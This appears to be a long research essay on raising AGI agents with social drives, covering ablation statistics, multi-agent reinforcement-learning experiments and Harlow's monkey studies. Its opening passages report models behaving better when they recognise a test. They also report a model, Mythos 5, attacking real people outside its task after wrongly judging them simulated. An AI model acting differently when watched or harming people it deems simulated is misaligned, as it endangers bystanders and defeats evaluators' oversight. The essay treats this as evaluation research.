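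To check such methods, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a symbol to its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, then tried to predict the symbol from the model's earlier activity. The best versions of three methods had median scores of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The symbol is an imperfect guide, since its use correlated much more with exam-style formatting than with signs of what the tester wanted, but it should have made the task easier.

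Changing a model's internal activity can reveal more than reading it. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic suppressed activity related to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, so some of its good behaviour probably depended on noticing that the situation was fake. But Donnelly and colleagues cite work finding that adding or deleting remarks about being in a test hardly changed open-weight models' answers.

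In a brain-like AGI, researchers could also record the social rewards, because programmers would have written the rules that produce them. A burst of Sympathy Reward when the stranger is freed would show that the drive is working. To test whether the drive sustains helping, researchers could switch it off in a copy of the agent and see whether the copy helps less over time.

Better tests would make agents less likely to recognize that they are being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was, so a stranger needs a believable reason to be trapped. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describes simulated work that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. Researchers should still measure how often agents recognize the test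 in each village separately, because agents raised without peers might find any stranger suspicious, and their low scores would then reflect suspicion as much as a lack of concern.

Bad behaviour still counts when the agent recognises that it is being tested, because an agent that harms people whenever it thinks they are simulated is dangerous if it can mistake real people for simulated ones. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated reruns of the situation, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated.

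### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose agents raised without peers score slightly lower than agents from the intact village, and the difference is not statistically significant. This means only that chance could easily have produced a difference of that size. The researchers may have had too few runs to detect a real effect. Lakens (2017) writes in *Equivalence Tests* that scientists often mistake such a result for proof that there is no effect.

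Nielsen, Gigante and Collier-Baker (2014), in *Direct cost does not impact on young children’s spontaneous helping behavior*, gave 45 four-year-olds a chance to help an adult get a reward out of a box. The researchers expected children who would lose the reward by helping to help less, but did not find this. Each of the three conditions had about 15 children. An experiment of that size misses a difference of half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individual results vary) about three times out of four, so the result is much weaker than the title suggests.

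A run of perfect results can mislead in the same way. Say researchers raise agents without peers using ten seeds, and all ten turn out kind. If the true failure rate were 26%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. In general, after n runs without a failure, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ruling out a 5% failure rate takes 59 runs without a failure, and ruling out 1% takes 299. Allowing for one failure raises the number for 5% to 93, and researchers have to decide to allow it before they start. If they plan 59 runs, see one failure and then continue to 93, their chance of wrongly passing a village with a 5% failure rate rises to about 7.5%.

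To show that two villages have nearly the same average, researchers can use an equivalence test. They first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they consider too small to matter. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (2026) explains the usual procedure of running two one-sided tests. One tests whether the true difference could be above the margin's upper limit, and the other tests whether it could be below the lower limit. If researchers can reject both possibilities, they conclude that the villages' averages are equivalent within the margin.

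Suppose the margin is 10 trials in either direction, scores have a standard deviation of 20, and agents without peers help in 2 fewer trials on average. With 69 runs per village, the 90% confidence interval for the difference goes from about −7.6 to 3.6. It lies within the margin, which is the same as passing both tests. With 10 runs per village, the interval goes from about −17.5 to 13.5, so the results would show neither a difference nor equivalence.

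| What researchers want to show | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 26% | 10, with no failures |
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 with no failures, or 93 with at most one |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299, with no failures |
| A difference, if the true one is 1 standard deviation | About 17 per village |
| A difference, if the true one is half a standard deviation | About 64 per village |
| Equivalence within half a standard deviation, if there is no true difference | About 69 per village |

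The last three rows assume roughly bell-shaped scores and an 80% chance of success. Showing equivalence takes more runs than the 17 that are enough to detect a large difference, mostly because the difference being tested is smaller. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs, whichever test researchers use. At 69 runs for each of its seven villages, the leave-one-out design needs 483 runs, compared with 70 in the earlier estimate.

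### Choosing the margin

Researchers should fix the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they can nearly always find one that gives the answer they want. The margin can't be zero, because, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, no statistical procedure can confirm that two groups are exactly the same. For back pain measured on a 100-millimetre scale, the paper gives a margin of 9 millimetres, the change at which patients begin to feel slightly better.

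Other researchers choose margins that are less directly tied to what matters. *Two-dimensional reward evaluation in mice* used 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how much mice had varied in earlier studies. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a repeat of a brain-stimulation experiment, used the effect size that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. This second method is a sensible way to judge whether an earlier study was large enough, but it doesn't show how much unkindness a developer can accept.

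For an upbringing, the margin should depend on how much loss the developer would accept for the time saved. A developer might accept 5 fewer acts of help in 100 if leaving out live company saved four months, but none if it saved a day. The margin is better stated in trials than in standard deviations, because a noisier test has a larger standard deviation and so would allow a larger real loss. If the developer would be happy to see agents improve, only the lower limit matters, and about 50 runs per village are enough instead of 69.

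Small losses can also add up. If a developer removes six components, each with a possible loss of 10 trials, the agents could in principle lose 60. This is another reason to test the village that remains after all the removals.

### Faults in reinforcement-learning experiments

Reinforcement-learning researchers have often used very few runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis of a set of Atari games, in which comparing average scores from five runs per game made a useless change look beneficial more than half the time. *Residual Advantage* (2026) still compares its methods on three seeds. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a single seed is sometimes enough for measuring something that varies little within one trained system. It isn't enough for an ablation of an upbringing, which compares the effects of different training.

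More test trials cannot replace more seeds. Suppose agents take a 100-trial test, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 trials. Chance adds variation with a standard deviation of about 4, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 4²), or about 20.4. Even unlimited test trials would reduce this only to 20. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore averages the test episodes within each run and treats only the training seeds as independent. Twenty agents that grow up together in the village influence one another, so they count as one run.

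Sometimes, though, the test itself is the main source of variation. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separated the variation due to seeds, to the maps used for testing and to chance during the test. The variation in one common pass-or-fail verdict came mostly from chance during the test, so that verdict needs more trials.

Reporting only the best run is worse than using few runs. If scores average 50 trials with a standard deviation of 20, the best of ten runs will typically score about 81 and the best of three about 67, so a village with ten runs would look 14 trials better than an identical village with three.

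An average can also hide two different kinds of outcome. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two common algorithms on 59 control tasks, with 100 runs of each algorithm on each task. Only about 32% of the sets of scores were compatible with a bell curve. In one task, 30% of the runs failed, yet the range within one standard deviation of the average did not include them. Similarly, if 70% of agents help in 95 trials and 30% help in 5, the average is 68, which is far from every agent's score.

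Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. They warn against using standard errors or confidence intervals to show how much runs differ, because both shrink as the number of runs grows, however unreliable the training is. The survey describes another popular measure, the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs. It is useful for comparing algorithms, but if a fifth of the agents turned out cruel, it would discard all the cruel ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises reporting the worst results as well when safety matters. However, in a village where 5% of runs fail, a set of ten runs will contain no failures 60% of the time.

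In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain how to calculate the number of runs in advance, and warn that a test's error rates can be wrong when the results don't fit its assumptions. When results have two peaks, defining failure beforehand and comparing failure rates is safer. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 30% takes about 62 runs per village. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) identify experimenter bias as another problem, which is a reason to have someone score the agents without knowing how they grew up.

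Researchers who make many comparisons will find some differences by luck. Six components and three outcomes give 18 comparisons. If no component mattered and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would be 60%. Choosing one main outcome in advance reduces the comparisons to six, and dividing the 5% level by six keeps the total risk of a false alarm at about 5%. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation then takes about 26 runs per village instead of 17.

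If researchers make this correction without adding runs, they are more likely to miss a component that matters. A false alarm only makes a developer keep a useless component, but a missed effect could produce an agent that doesn't care about people, so it is safer to keep every component by default and remove one only after an equivalence test supports removing it.

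## Removing components in multi-agent reinforcement learning

Nobody has built the simulated village, but researchers have trained artificial agents together in simpler worlds and removed parts of those worlds to see what the agents then failed to learn. The agents are rewarded for finding a route, eating fruit or scoring points. Hardly any are rewarded for another agent's happiness, so the experiments are better evidence about social skills than about social motives.

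The most thorough example comes from Google DeepMind. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained agents to learn a route by watching an expert and to keep using it after the expert had gone, an ability they call cultural transmission. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), gives more detail about what they removed.

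### Copying a route from an expert

The agent moves around a simulated landscape with at least four coloured spheres. It earns a point for entering the spheres in a hidden circular order and loses a point for entering a wrong one. The positions and the order change in every episode, so the agent cannot memorise the answer during training. It has to find the order by trial and error or by watching the expert, a character scripted to follow the correct order. Going round in either direction earns points, so with n spheres a random guess at the order is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, which is 1/3 for four spheres and 1/12 for five.

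To measure what an agent gets from the expert, the team tests it with the expert present for the whole episode, for the first half only, and not at all. If the agent's scores are A_full, A_half and A_solo, and E is the expert's own score, then the agent's cultural transmission score is:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

The table shows what this gives for some invented agents when the expert scores 20.

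| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the order alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows the expert but remembers nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows and remembers, both imperfectly | 16 | 14 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Never scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An independent agent does equally well in all three tests, so both differences are zero. A pure follower matches the expert while the expert is there and earns nothing afterwards, which gives ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route loses nothing when the expert leaves, so it gets 1. CT is not enough by itself, as the last two rows show. A score of 0.75 can come from perfect following or from a mixture of mediocre following and memory, and a score of 0 can mean independence or complete failure.

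A high CT could also arise if the expert's presence merely prompted the agent to do something it would have done anyway. The team ruled this out with a test from animal research, in which a task has two equally good solutions and each subject sees only one. Here the solutions are the two directions around the circle. In 1,000 trials, every full circuit the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown.

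In some tests the expert was a recording of a human player, which the agent could not affect. Copying a route therefore doesn't require a demonstrator who responds to the learner, which fits Byrnes's suspicion that children learn mostly by watching. But these agents also moved around and collected points themselves, unlike the passive Atari agents that learned poorly from another agent's games.

### What happened when the team removed each ingredient

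The full method has five ingredients besides the neural network. The learner has a memory and an "attention loss", an extra training target that makes it estimate where the expert is. The other three belong to the environment: the expert, the expert's disappearance at random moments (expert dropout), and worlds that become more varied as the agent improves. The team trained each reduced version with ten seeds.

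| Ingredient removed | What the agents had instead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Nobody to watch | Score of 0, because the agents avoided the spheres |
| Memory | A network of equal size that keeps nothing from one moment to the next | Score of 0 |
| Attention loss | An expert, but no training to notice it | Score of 0, with the expert treated as background noise |
| Expert dropout | An expert that never left | The agents followed but did not remember |
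| Adaptive variety | A random mixture of easy and hard worlds | About half the CT of the full method in complex worlds |
| Adaptive variety | The hardest worlds from the start | Hardly any learning |

Solitary agents avoided the spheres because most guesses lost them points. Agents whose expert never left learned faster at first, since they could always rely on it. But when the team let the expert demonstrate for 900 steps and then removed it, these agents could not carry on. Agents trained with expert dropout kept scoring well for several more periods of 900 steps, although no training episode had lasted longer than 1,800 steps.

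The team also examined the networks to see what the attention loss had changed. Agents trained with the loss had a few artificial neurons whose activity showed whether the expert was present, while agents trained without it had none. This partly answers Gomez-Marin's complaint that removing a part shows how to block a behaviour without explaining the behaviour.

### Why agents stopped relying on the expert

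In an easy world with four spheres and no obstacles, agents went through four phases. At first they explored with little success. Then they learned to follow the expert, and their CT rose to 0.75. Next they learned to remember the route, and their CT approached 1. Finally they learned to find the order by themselves, so their CT fell back towards 0 while their points kept rising. They overtook the expert, which wasted time by going through the centre of each sphere when touching the edge was enough.

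An expert is useful only while it knows something that the agent cannot find out more easily on its own. With four spheres, one random order in three is correct, so the agent can soon find the answer with a few experiments at the start of an episode. The 2022 version therefore recommends keeping tasks hard enough that the expert still has an advantage. In one experiment, the program enlarged the world whenever the agent's CT passed 0.8, and CT then stayed above 0.7 until the end of training. In the full method, seven features of the training varied in this way, including obstacles, bumpy ground and the expert's speed.

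A developer might well prefer the agents from the fourth phase, since they no longer need an expert. According to the team, agents that had never learned from an expert did not reach this phase. If so, agents need the expert only during training, and researchers who removed it only from trained agents would miss its importance. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the solitary agents trained with five spheres, which makes the task harder to solve by guessing.

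### Whether the ingredients are a minimal sufficient set

Bhoopchand and colleagues call their ingredients a minimal sufficient "starter kit". Removing one ingredient at a time is the right way to test whether the set is minimal, but the answer depends on which outcome the kit is meant to produce. Agents still learned to follow without dropout, and in simple worlds they learned to both follow and remember without adaptive variety. The team concedes that cultural transmission can emerge without adaptive variety. The kit is therefore at best minimal for remembering routes in complex worlds.

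However, the team tested the removal of only one ingredient, adaptive variety, in complex worlds. They removed the expert, memory, attention loss and dropout in flat worlds of fixed size, to give the weakened agents a better chance. This limitation is less serious than it sounds, because the adaptive program begins with worlds much like these simple ones and makes them harder only after agents have started to learn socially. Agents that score nothing at the beginning would probably never progress.

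Removing the expert also removed expert dropout and the attention loss, since both require an expert. The zero in the first row of the table is therefore the combined effect of removing all three. Agents that had an expert but no attention loss also scored zero, so the expert did not help agents that were not trained to attend to it. The expert's value depended on a property of the learner, much as the value of an upbringing depends on the drives it acts on.

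These removals also don't show that the kit is the only one that works. The team attributes the solitary agents' failure to exploration that was too unstructured for the task, and it trained the reduced agents in the same way as the full ones, apparently without retuning them. A learner with a better way of exploring might succeed without an expert. Even for this learner, a success rate of up to 26% would still be plausible after ten failures in ten runs. The team's own answer to whether the kit is sufficient for other kinds of task is "a qualified 'no'."

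For a developer who wants kind agents, the bigger limitation is that an agent's reward never depends on how the expert fares. If the expert demonstrates a wrong route, the agent copies it and keeps losing points after the expert has left, because it met only near-perfect experts in training. The team suggests adding unreliable experts, and experts with other goals, so that agents learn whom to copy. This would make the agents better at judging information, but not necessarily more caring.

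### Why ordinary agents ignore experts

DeepMind's task is a larger version of one in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2021). In that task, agents moved around a small grid with three goals to visit in a hidden order, and lost 1.5 points for entering a wrong goal. They shared the grid with two experts but got no reward for copying them. Agents with an ordinary learning method failed on all five seeds. They entered one goal, which always earned a point, and then stopped.

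The reason lies in how such agents learn. After an episode, the method makes each action more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed:

change = (adjustment that makes the action more likely) × (reward that followed)

A novice that watches an expert open a door but earns no reward in that episode learns nothing from watching. Ndousse and colleagues therefore gave their agents a second task, predicting what they would see next. When an expert does something unexpected, the agent's prediction is wrong, and the agent learns from the error even without a reward. With this addition, most seeds learned the task, and most of those outperformed the experts. These agents waited while an expert took the penalties involved in finding the correct order, then followed the expert.

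Agents that had the prediction task but no experts failed on every seed, so the experts were necessary here. The prediction task was replaceable, since agents that instead reconstructed what they were currently seeing also learned from the experts, though prediction gave better results. Agents with neither task failed, as DeepMind's agents later did without an attention loss. The experts' skill also mattered. Agents with imperfect experts still did better than solitary agents, but they surpassed the experts in only one seed out of five.

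The penalty for wrong goals and the time agents spent alone also affected the result. When the team removed the penalty, agents learned by trial and error and did not come to rely on the experts. One agent that always had experts around could at first do the task alone, but it began to lose this ability after about 500,000 episodes. When the team continued training it from that point with three quarters of its episodes solitary, it kept its independent skill, could still learn from experts, and did better alone than agents that had always trained alone. This result comes from one seed, but expert dropout had a similar effect in DeepMind's experiment.

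The team deliberately made agents change colour from red to blue as they earned points, so that a novice could see who was doing well, but it never removed this feature. When the team added two agents that moved at random, the learners still did better than solitary agents, but it is unknown whether they would have done so without the colours.

### When agents learn to trade

In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022), the outcome is exchange between agents. Apple farmers harvest apples easily but get more reward from eating bananas, and the reverse is true of banana farmers. All the agents can gain from trading, but they begin with no concept of trade.

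Whether the agents learned to trade depended on how their world let them exchange fruit. In the main version, an agent could announce an offer, such as one apple for one banana. When two nearby agents had compatible offers, the program swapped their fruit at once, and trade soon became common. In other versions, agents could only drop fruit on the ground or hand it to the nearest agent, and they stopped using these actions after briefly trying them. An agent that gives away an apple has no guarantee of getting anything back. Johanson and colleagues believe that people would learn to trade with such simple actions, so part of the agents' apparent social skill came from the rules of their world.

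Small changes to those rules also affected trade. When the program swapped fruit only if two offers matched exactly, trade almost disappeared in 4 of 14 settings. An agent willing to give two bananas for an apple could no longer trade with one asking for only one banana for an apple.

Hunger was a less obvious component. Agents lost a point per step if they had not eaten for 30 steps. Without this penalty, virtually no trade emerged and the agents earned less reward in total, even though agents with hunger soon learned to avoid the penalty almost entirely. Johanson and colleagues gave two explanations. Agents without hunger ate their fruit immediately and had none left to experiment with. Apple farmers also spent their time trying to harvest bananas, which had only a 5% chance of success per step, instead of growing apples that they could sell.

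To separate these explanations, the team left hunger out and made it impossible for farmers to harvest the other fruit. Trade returned, though more slowly. The slower start suggests that spare fruit mattered too, but hunger was not strictly necessary. The results fit this rule:

workable offers and (hunger or strict specialisation)

This rule has the same form as the village rule in which a caregiver and peers can replace each other. A leave-one-out experiment in the original world would have shown hunger to be necessary, because farmers there could harvest both fruits. The rule also holds only for a capable learner. With an older learning algorithm in the same world, at least half the agents never learned to feed themselves properly, and none traded.

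A low movement penalty was another condition with a possible substitute. When the penalty for each step was four times as large, trade between agents largely disappeared. Agents learned to trade reliably under the same high penalty when the world had a marketplace with a fixed location and a fixed offer.

### A pointless rule and a variety of partners

Rules can also be part of an upbringing. In 2022 Raphael Köster and colleagues trained agents to gather berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect after a delay, so agents had trouble connecting the harm to the berry. They learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when eating it was taboo and other agents punished it. Surprisingly, adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, raised the agents' overall returns further.

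The pointless rule helped because it gave agents more practice at enforcing rules. Agents learned to obey only after others had learned to punish, so anything that sped up enforcement also sped up obedience. A developer listing useful components would almost certainly leave such a rule out. Removing it would reveal its importance only in an environment that also had a useful rule for it to support. The experiment does not show that pointless rules are good for children, or that the agents cared about those they protected from poison.

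Around the same time, Kevin McKee and colleagues varied agents' surroundings and their partners separately, which most studies do not. Training in many different computer-generated levels made agents better at levels they had never seen, but sometimes worse at familiar ones. Training with a more diverse group of partners helped in some games but not in others. Variety in surroundings and variety in partners should therefore be listed as separate components, since the benefit of one does not predict the benefit of the other.

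### Training language models to cooperate

More recent experiments start with language models, which have already learned much about human social behaviour from text. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had models play games in which each player does best by being greedy, but both do badly if both are greedy. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In another, players divided hats, books and balls that were worth different amounts to each of them. In a third, players exchanged messages before dividing coins and could lie about the coins' value to them.

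Ordinary reinforcement learning made the models greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they started out fairly cooperative but stopped cooperating with training. A humanlike starting point therefore did not prevent them from becoming greedy in an environment that rewarded each player only for its own gains.

The team's remedy adds a term to the learning rule. When an agent's own recent results have been good, the term strengthens actions that benefit its partner. When they have been bad, it strengthens actions that harm the partner. Roughly:

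learning signal = own gain + β × partner's gain × own recent gains

Here β sets the strength of the extra term, and "gain" means how much better the result was than expected. The agents also played against earlier versions of themselves, and the program compared each game with others that had started from the same random conditions. The team removed these three parts one at a time and ran each version with three seeds. The table gives the average rewards.

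| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Dividing items | Dividing coins after messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without comparison of similar games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the extra term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Purely greedy play | 1.0 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

The extra term was necessary in every game. Of the three parts, only the earlier versions are clearly a component of the environment, since they determine whom the agent meets. They made a large difference in one game and little difference in the other two. Without the extra term, a varied set of partners did nothing to prevent greed.

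Three seeds are very few for such conclusions. In the main experiments, two of eight seeds became greedy even with the full method. If a quarter of runs fail, there is a 42% chance that three runs all succeed, so a version can look reliable by luck. The collapse without the extra term is convincing because it happened on every seed and in every game, but the smaller differences in the table are not convincing.

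The agents' cooperation was also conditional. When Piche and colleagues paired them with partners that always tried to cooperate in the coin game, the agents took advantage, earning 44.9 to their partners' 37.1. Agents rewarded instead for the sum of both players' gains came closer to generosity. They averaged 49.9 with one another, near the maximum, but only 17.5 against greedy agents, which earned 50.6.

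In 2026 Marissa Weis and colleagues got agents to cooperate by varying their partners, without a special learning rule. The agents could adapt during a game and were trained against a diverse mixture of opponents, so each had to work out what sort of partner it was facing. This made them responsive to pressure, and when two of them met, each tried to influence the other until they settled on cooperating. Partner variety mattered more here than in the study by Piche and colleagues, but the two studies used different learners and mixtures of partners, so they do not contradict each other, and in both an agent cooperates because doing so increases its own reward.

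### An expert that made no difference

Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, tested whether experts help learners in a much richer world, a multi-agent version of Craftax. In this game, which is modelled on Minecraft, players gather materials, make tools, avoid monsters and try to complete 22 achievements. The team placed learners among trained experts but made the experts invisible to some learners. These learners could still use any table or furnace an expert had built, so the comparison isolated the effect of watching the experts.

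Watching the experts had no measurable benefit. Learners that could see them averaged 14.4 achievements, compared with 15.4 for learners that could not. Adding a prediction task like the one Ndousse and colleagues used raised the average for learners that could see the experts to 15.4. The CT scores were about −0.06 without the prediction task and −0.01 with it, both within the margin of error of zero.

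Ye and colleagues conclude that current methods are poor at learning from others in this world, but their figures suggest another explanation, which is that the experts had almost nothing left to teach. The experts averaged only 15.8 achievements, compared with 15.4 for learners that never saw them. Even if watching had raised learners to the experts' level, CT would have been only (15.8 − 15.4)/15.8, or about 0.03, which is smaller than the margin of error. The same thing happened in the last phase in DeepMind's easy world, where agents no longer needed the expert. A better test would use stronger experts or stop the training earlier.

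Their CT also measures something different from DeepMind's. DeepMind put one trained agent through three tests, while Ye and colleagues compared agents trained separately under three conditions. An agent that learned from an expert early on and then became independent would score near 0 on DeepMind's version but could score well above 0 on theirs.

In another experiment, four agents learned together without experts and reached difficult achievements more often than an agent learning alone. When they used a crafting table, another agent had built it more than 90% of the time, compared with the 75% expected if they had chosen among the four agents' tables at random. The team attributes the improvement to shared tools. This is plausible, since a ready-made table saves an agent from gathering wood, but the team did not test it by making other agents' tables unusable. If the explanation is right,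 other agents can help a learner that pays no attention to them, just by changing its environment.

Agents in this world also tended to drift apart, which gave them fewer chances to watch each other. Rewarding them for staying close kept them together, but they then completed fewer achievements. Staying close reduced their exploration, and they could not gain enough from watching others to make up for it.

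### Which components have mattered repeatedly

Of the components removed in these experiments, a skilled companion to watch has mattered most clearly, specifically for learning skills that an agent is unlikely to discover alone. The evidence comes from two studies with closely related tasks, so their results are not fully independent. In both, mistakes were heavily penalized and the learner had help in noticing the companion. Where agents could learn alone without large penalties, they stopped using skilled companions or never started. The value of such companions therefore probably differs from skill to skill, and developers should test them on skills that solitary agents fail to learn.

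Time without that companion mattered for remembering and for independence in the same two studies. Researchers could easily leave it off a list of components because it is an absence. In the village, agents whose caregiver never leaves might behave well only in the caregiver's presence. A leave-one-out experiment that compares constant care with no care would not reveal this, so researchers would have to vary how often the caregiver goes away.

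Variety has helped too, but less consistently. Worlds that grew harder as agents improved were important for learning in complex surroundings, and varied places helped agents cope with new ones. Varied partners sometimes kept cooperation from collapsing, but in other cases made little difference. The rules for interacting could determine whether trade appeared, and affected how well agents learned to enforce a taboo. Hunger and a pointless taboo both proved useful, so researchers should be slow to discard a component just because it looks unpleasant or silly.

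None of these experiments measured whether an agent cares about anyone. The closest they came to a social drive was the reward for both players' gains, which changed the agents' generosity more than any change of partners did. Nobody has yet removed parts of the upbringing of agents with such a reward one by one, and the results could be quite different. An agent with Approval Reward, for example, would have its own reason to watch the people around it, so it might not need an attention loss to notice an expert. It might also need something that none of these agents did, such as a companion who notices it in return.

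## Raising animals without a mother, peers or their own species

Monkeys have real social instincts, unlike the artificial agents described so far. An infant rhesus macaque clings to its mother for its first weeks, starts exploring at about two months, and from six months until puberty spends most of its social life playing with other young monkeys. In the 1950s the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin began raising infants without parts of this upbringing, and other laboratories continued this work for decades.

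### Separating food from comfort

Most psychologists at the time thought an infant loved its mother because she fed it. Harlow came to doubt this partly by accident, after his laboratory took more than 60 newborn monkeys from their mothers and bottle-fed them. The infants clung to the gauze diapers that covered their cage floors and had tantrums when staff took the diapers away for washing. Infants on bare wire floors had trouble surviving their first five days.

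*The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958) describes giving eight newborn monkeys two artificial mothers each. Both mothers were warm, but one was covered in soft terry cloth and the other was bare wire mesh. The cloth mother fed four of the infants, and the wire mother fed the other four. Both groups spent far more time on the cloth mother throughout 165 days of testing. The infants fed by the wire mother became less interested in her as they grew, the opposite of what should have happened if love came from feeding.

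Some accounts leave out the group of infants fed by the cloth mother. *Adult Health and Early Life Adversity*, for example, says that the cloth mother never provided food. The infants' preference for her would still be striking, but Harlow needed to compare both groups to find that the milk made very little difference.

Harlow also put four of the infants in a strange room for three minutes at a time. When the cloth mother was there, they ran to it, held on, and after a few sessions began to explore the room from there. Without it they often froze, rocked or screamed, and their distress scores were about twice as high. The wire mother did not calm them, even if it had fed them. The cloth mother also did not calm four other monkeys that had grown up without an artificial mother. Soft surfaces attract infant monkeys from birth, but the cloth mother comforted only the monkeys that had grown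 up with it. This fits Byrnes's view that innate drives supply a motive and experience determines what that motive attaches to.

The cloth-mother experiment showed what infant monkeys wanted, which is not always what they need to develop well. Monkeys that had a cloth mother but no contact with other monkeys later played, mated and fought abnormally. A developer who asked a young AGI which companion it preferred could likewise mistake what it wants for what it needs.

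### Isolation of different lengths

In total isolation, an infant monkey lived alone from soon after birth and could not see, hear or touch other monkeys. In partial isolation, it could see and hear other monkeys but not touch them. The table compares these conditions with milder ones.

| Upbringing | Main result |
|---|---|
| Total isolation for 3 months | Severe shock on release, then recovery within about a month |
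| Total isolation for 6 months | Very little play with normal monkeys of the same age, and abnormal sexual and maternal behaviour in adulthood |
| Total isolation for 12 months | No play, and no defence against attack |
| Partial isolation for years | Blank staring in some monkeys, and self-biting |
| Mother but no peers for 4 or 8 months | Wariness of contact and more aggression towards peers |
| Peers all day but no mother | Constant clinging, anxiety and lasting abnormal habits |
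| Cloth mother, and peers for 2 or 3 hours a day | Low social rank, and more self-biting than in the other peer-raised group |

*Total social isolation in monkeys* (Harlow, Dodsworth and Harlow, 1965) reports that one of six monkeys isolated for three months refused to eat after the shock of its release and died.

The longer isolations did more damage, but the groups also differed in age. Monkeys isolated for a year were older when they met others, and so were the normal monkeys that Harlow's team used to test them. By that age normal monkeys had become aggressive, and they attacked the isolates so violently that the team stopped the test after ten weeks. The isolates may therefore have failed to play partly because of their test partners. Age at isolation probably matters as well as length, since isolating monkeys after 18 months of age did not have such consequences, according to a Columbia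 University lecture.

The sudden change from an empty chamber to a room full of monkeys could also explain some of the damage. Harlow and Suomi (1971), in *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys*, mention attempts to introduce isolates to their new surroundings gradually, but these helped less than company did. Showing monkeys slides during isolation also helped less than company. The slides were still pictures, so their failure is only weak evidence against raising an AGI on video.

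Total isolation also removes touch, movement, play, faces and most sensory variety at once, so its effects show that monkeys need at least some of these, but not which ones.

### A mother without peers, and peers without a mother

Bruce Alexander, who worked with Harlow, raised infant monkeys with their mothers but without peers for four or eight months. When the infants later met peers, they avoided contact and were more aggressive than usual, especially after eight months. A good mother therefore did not fully substitute for playmates.

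Some early results suggested that playmates could make up for the lack of a mother. "Social Deprivation in Monkeys," Harry and Margaret Harlow's 1962 article in *Scientific American*, proposed that peers might matter even more than mothers for emotional development. Infants that grew up with peers avoided many of the problems of isolated monkeys, but they clung to each other for much of the day.

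Brunelli, Blake and Willits (2014), in *Effects of a mechanical response-contingent surrogate on the development of behaviors*, explain why this clinging is a confound. A monkey doesn't break free when its partner clings to it, so neither of them can explore or play much. Removing the mother therefore also turns the peers from ordinary playmates into poor substitute mothers. If these monkeys play badly later, the cause may be the lack of a mother or just too little practice at playing.

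One way to reduce the clinging is to give each infant a cloth mother and let it meet peers for only a few hours a day. In *Long-Term Effects of Infant Rearing Condition on the Acquisition of Dominance Rank*, Bastian, Sponberg and colleagues (2003) compared three groups of monkeys, which spent their first six months with their mothers in a social group, with peers all day, or with peers for two or three hours a day. Both motherless groups had cloth mothers, so they differed mainly in how much time they spent with peers. From about one year of age, monkeys from all three groups lived together.

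The researchers then offered small amounts of peanuts, popcorn and fruit to provoke contests, and recorded which monkeys gave way.

| Monkeys tested | With mothers | With peers all day | With peers 2 or 3 hours a day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year-olds | 10 | 21 | 22 | Those with little peer contact ranked below both other groups, which did not differ |
| Adult females | 15 | 6 | 17 | Those with mothers ranked above both other groups |

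The adults' results suggest that all-day peers can't replace a mother, although only six of the adults had grown up with peers all day. If the researchers had studied only the three-year-olds, they might have concluded the opposite. The difference between the two motherless groups of adults was not quite significant. Time with peers seems to have helped despite the clinging. But rank measures how well a monkey competes, and competitive ability would be a very poor measure of an AGI's kindness.

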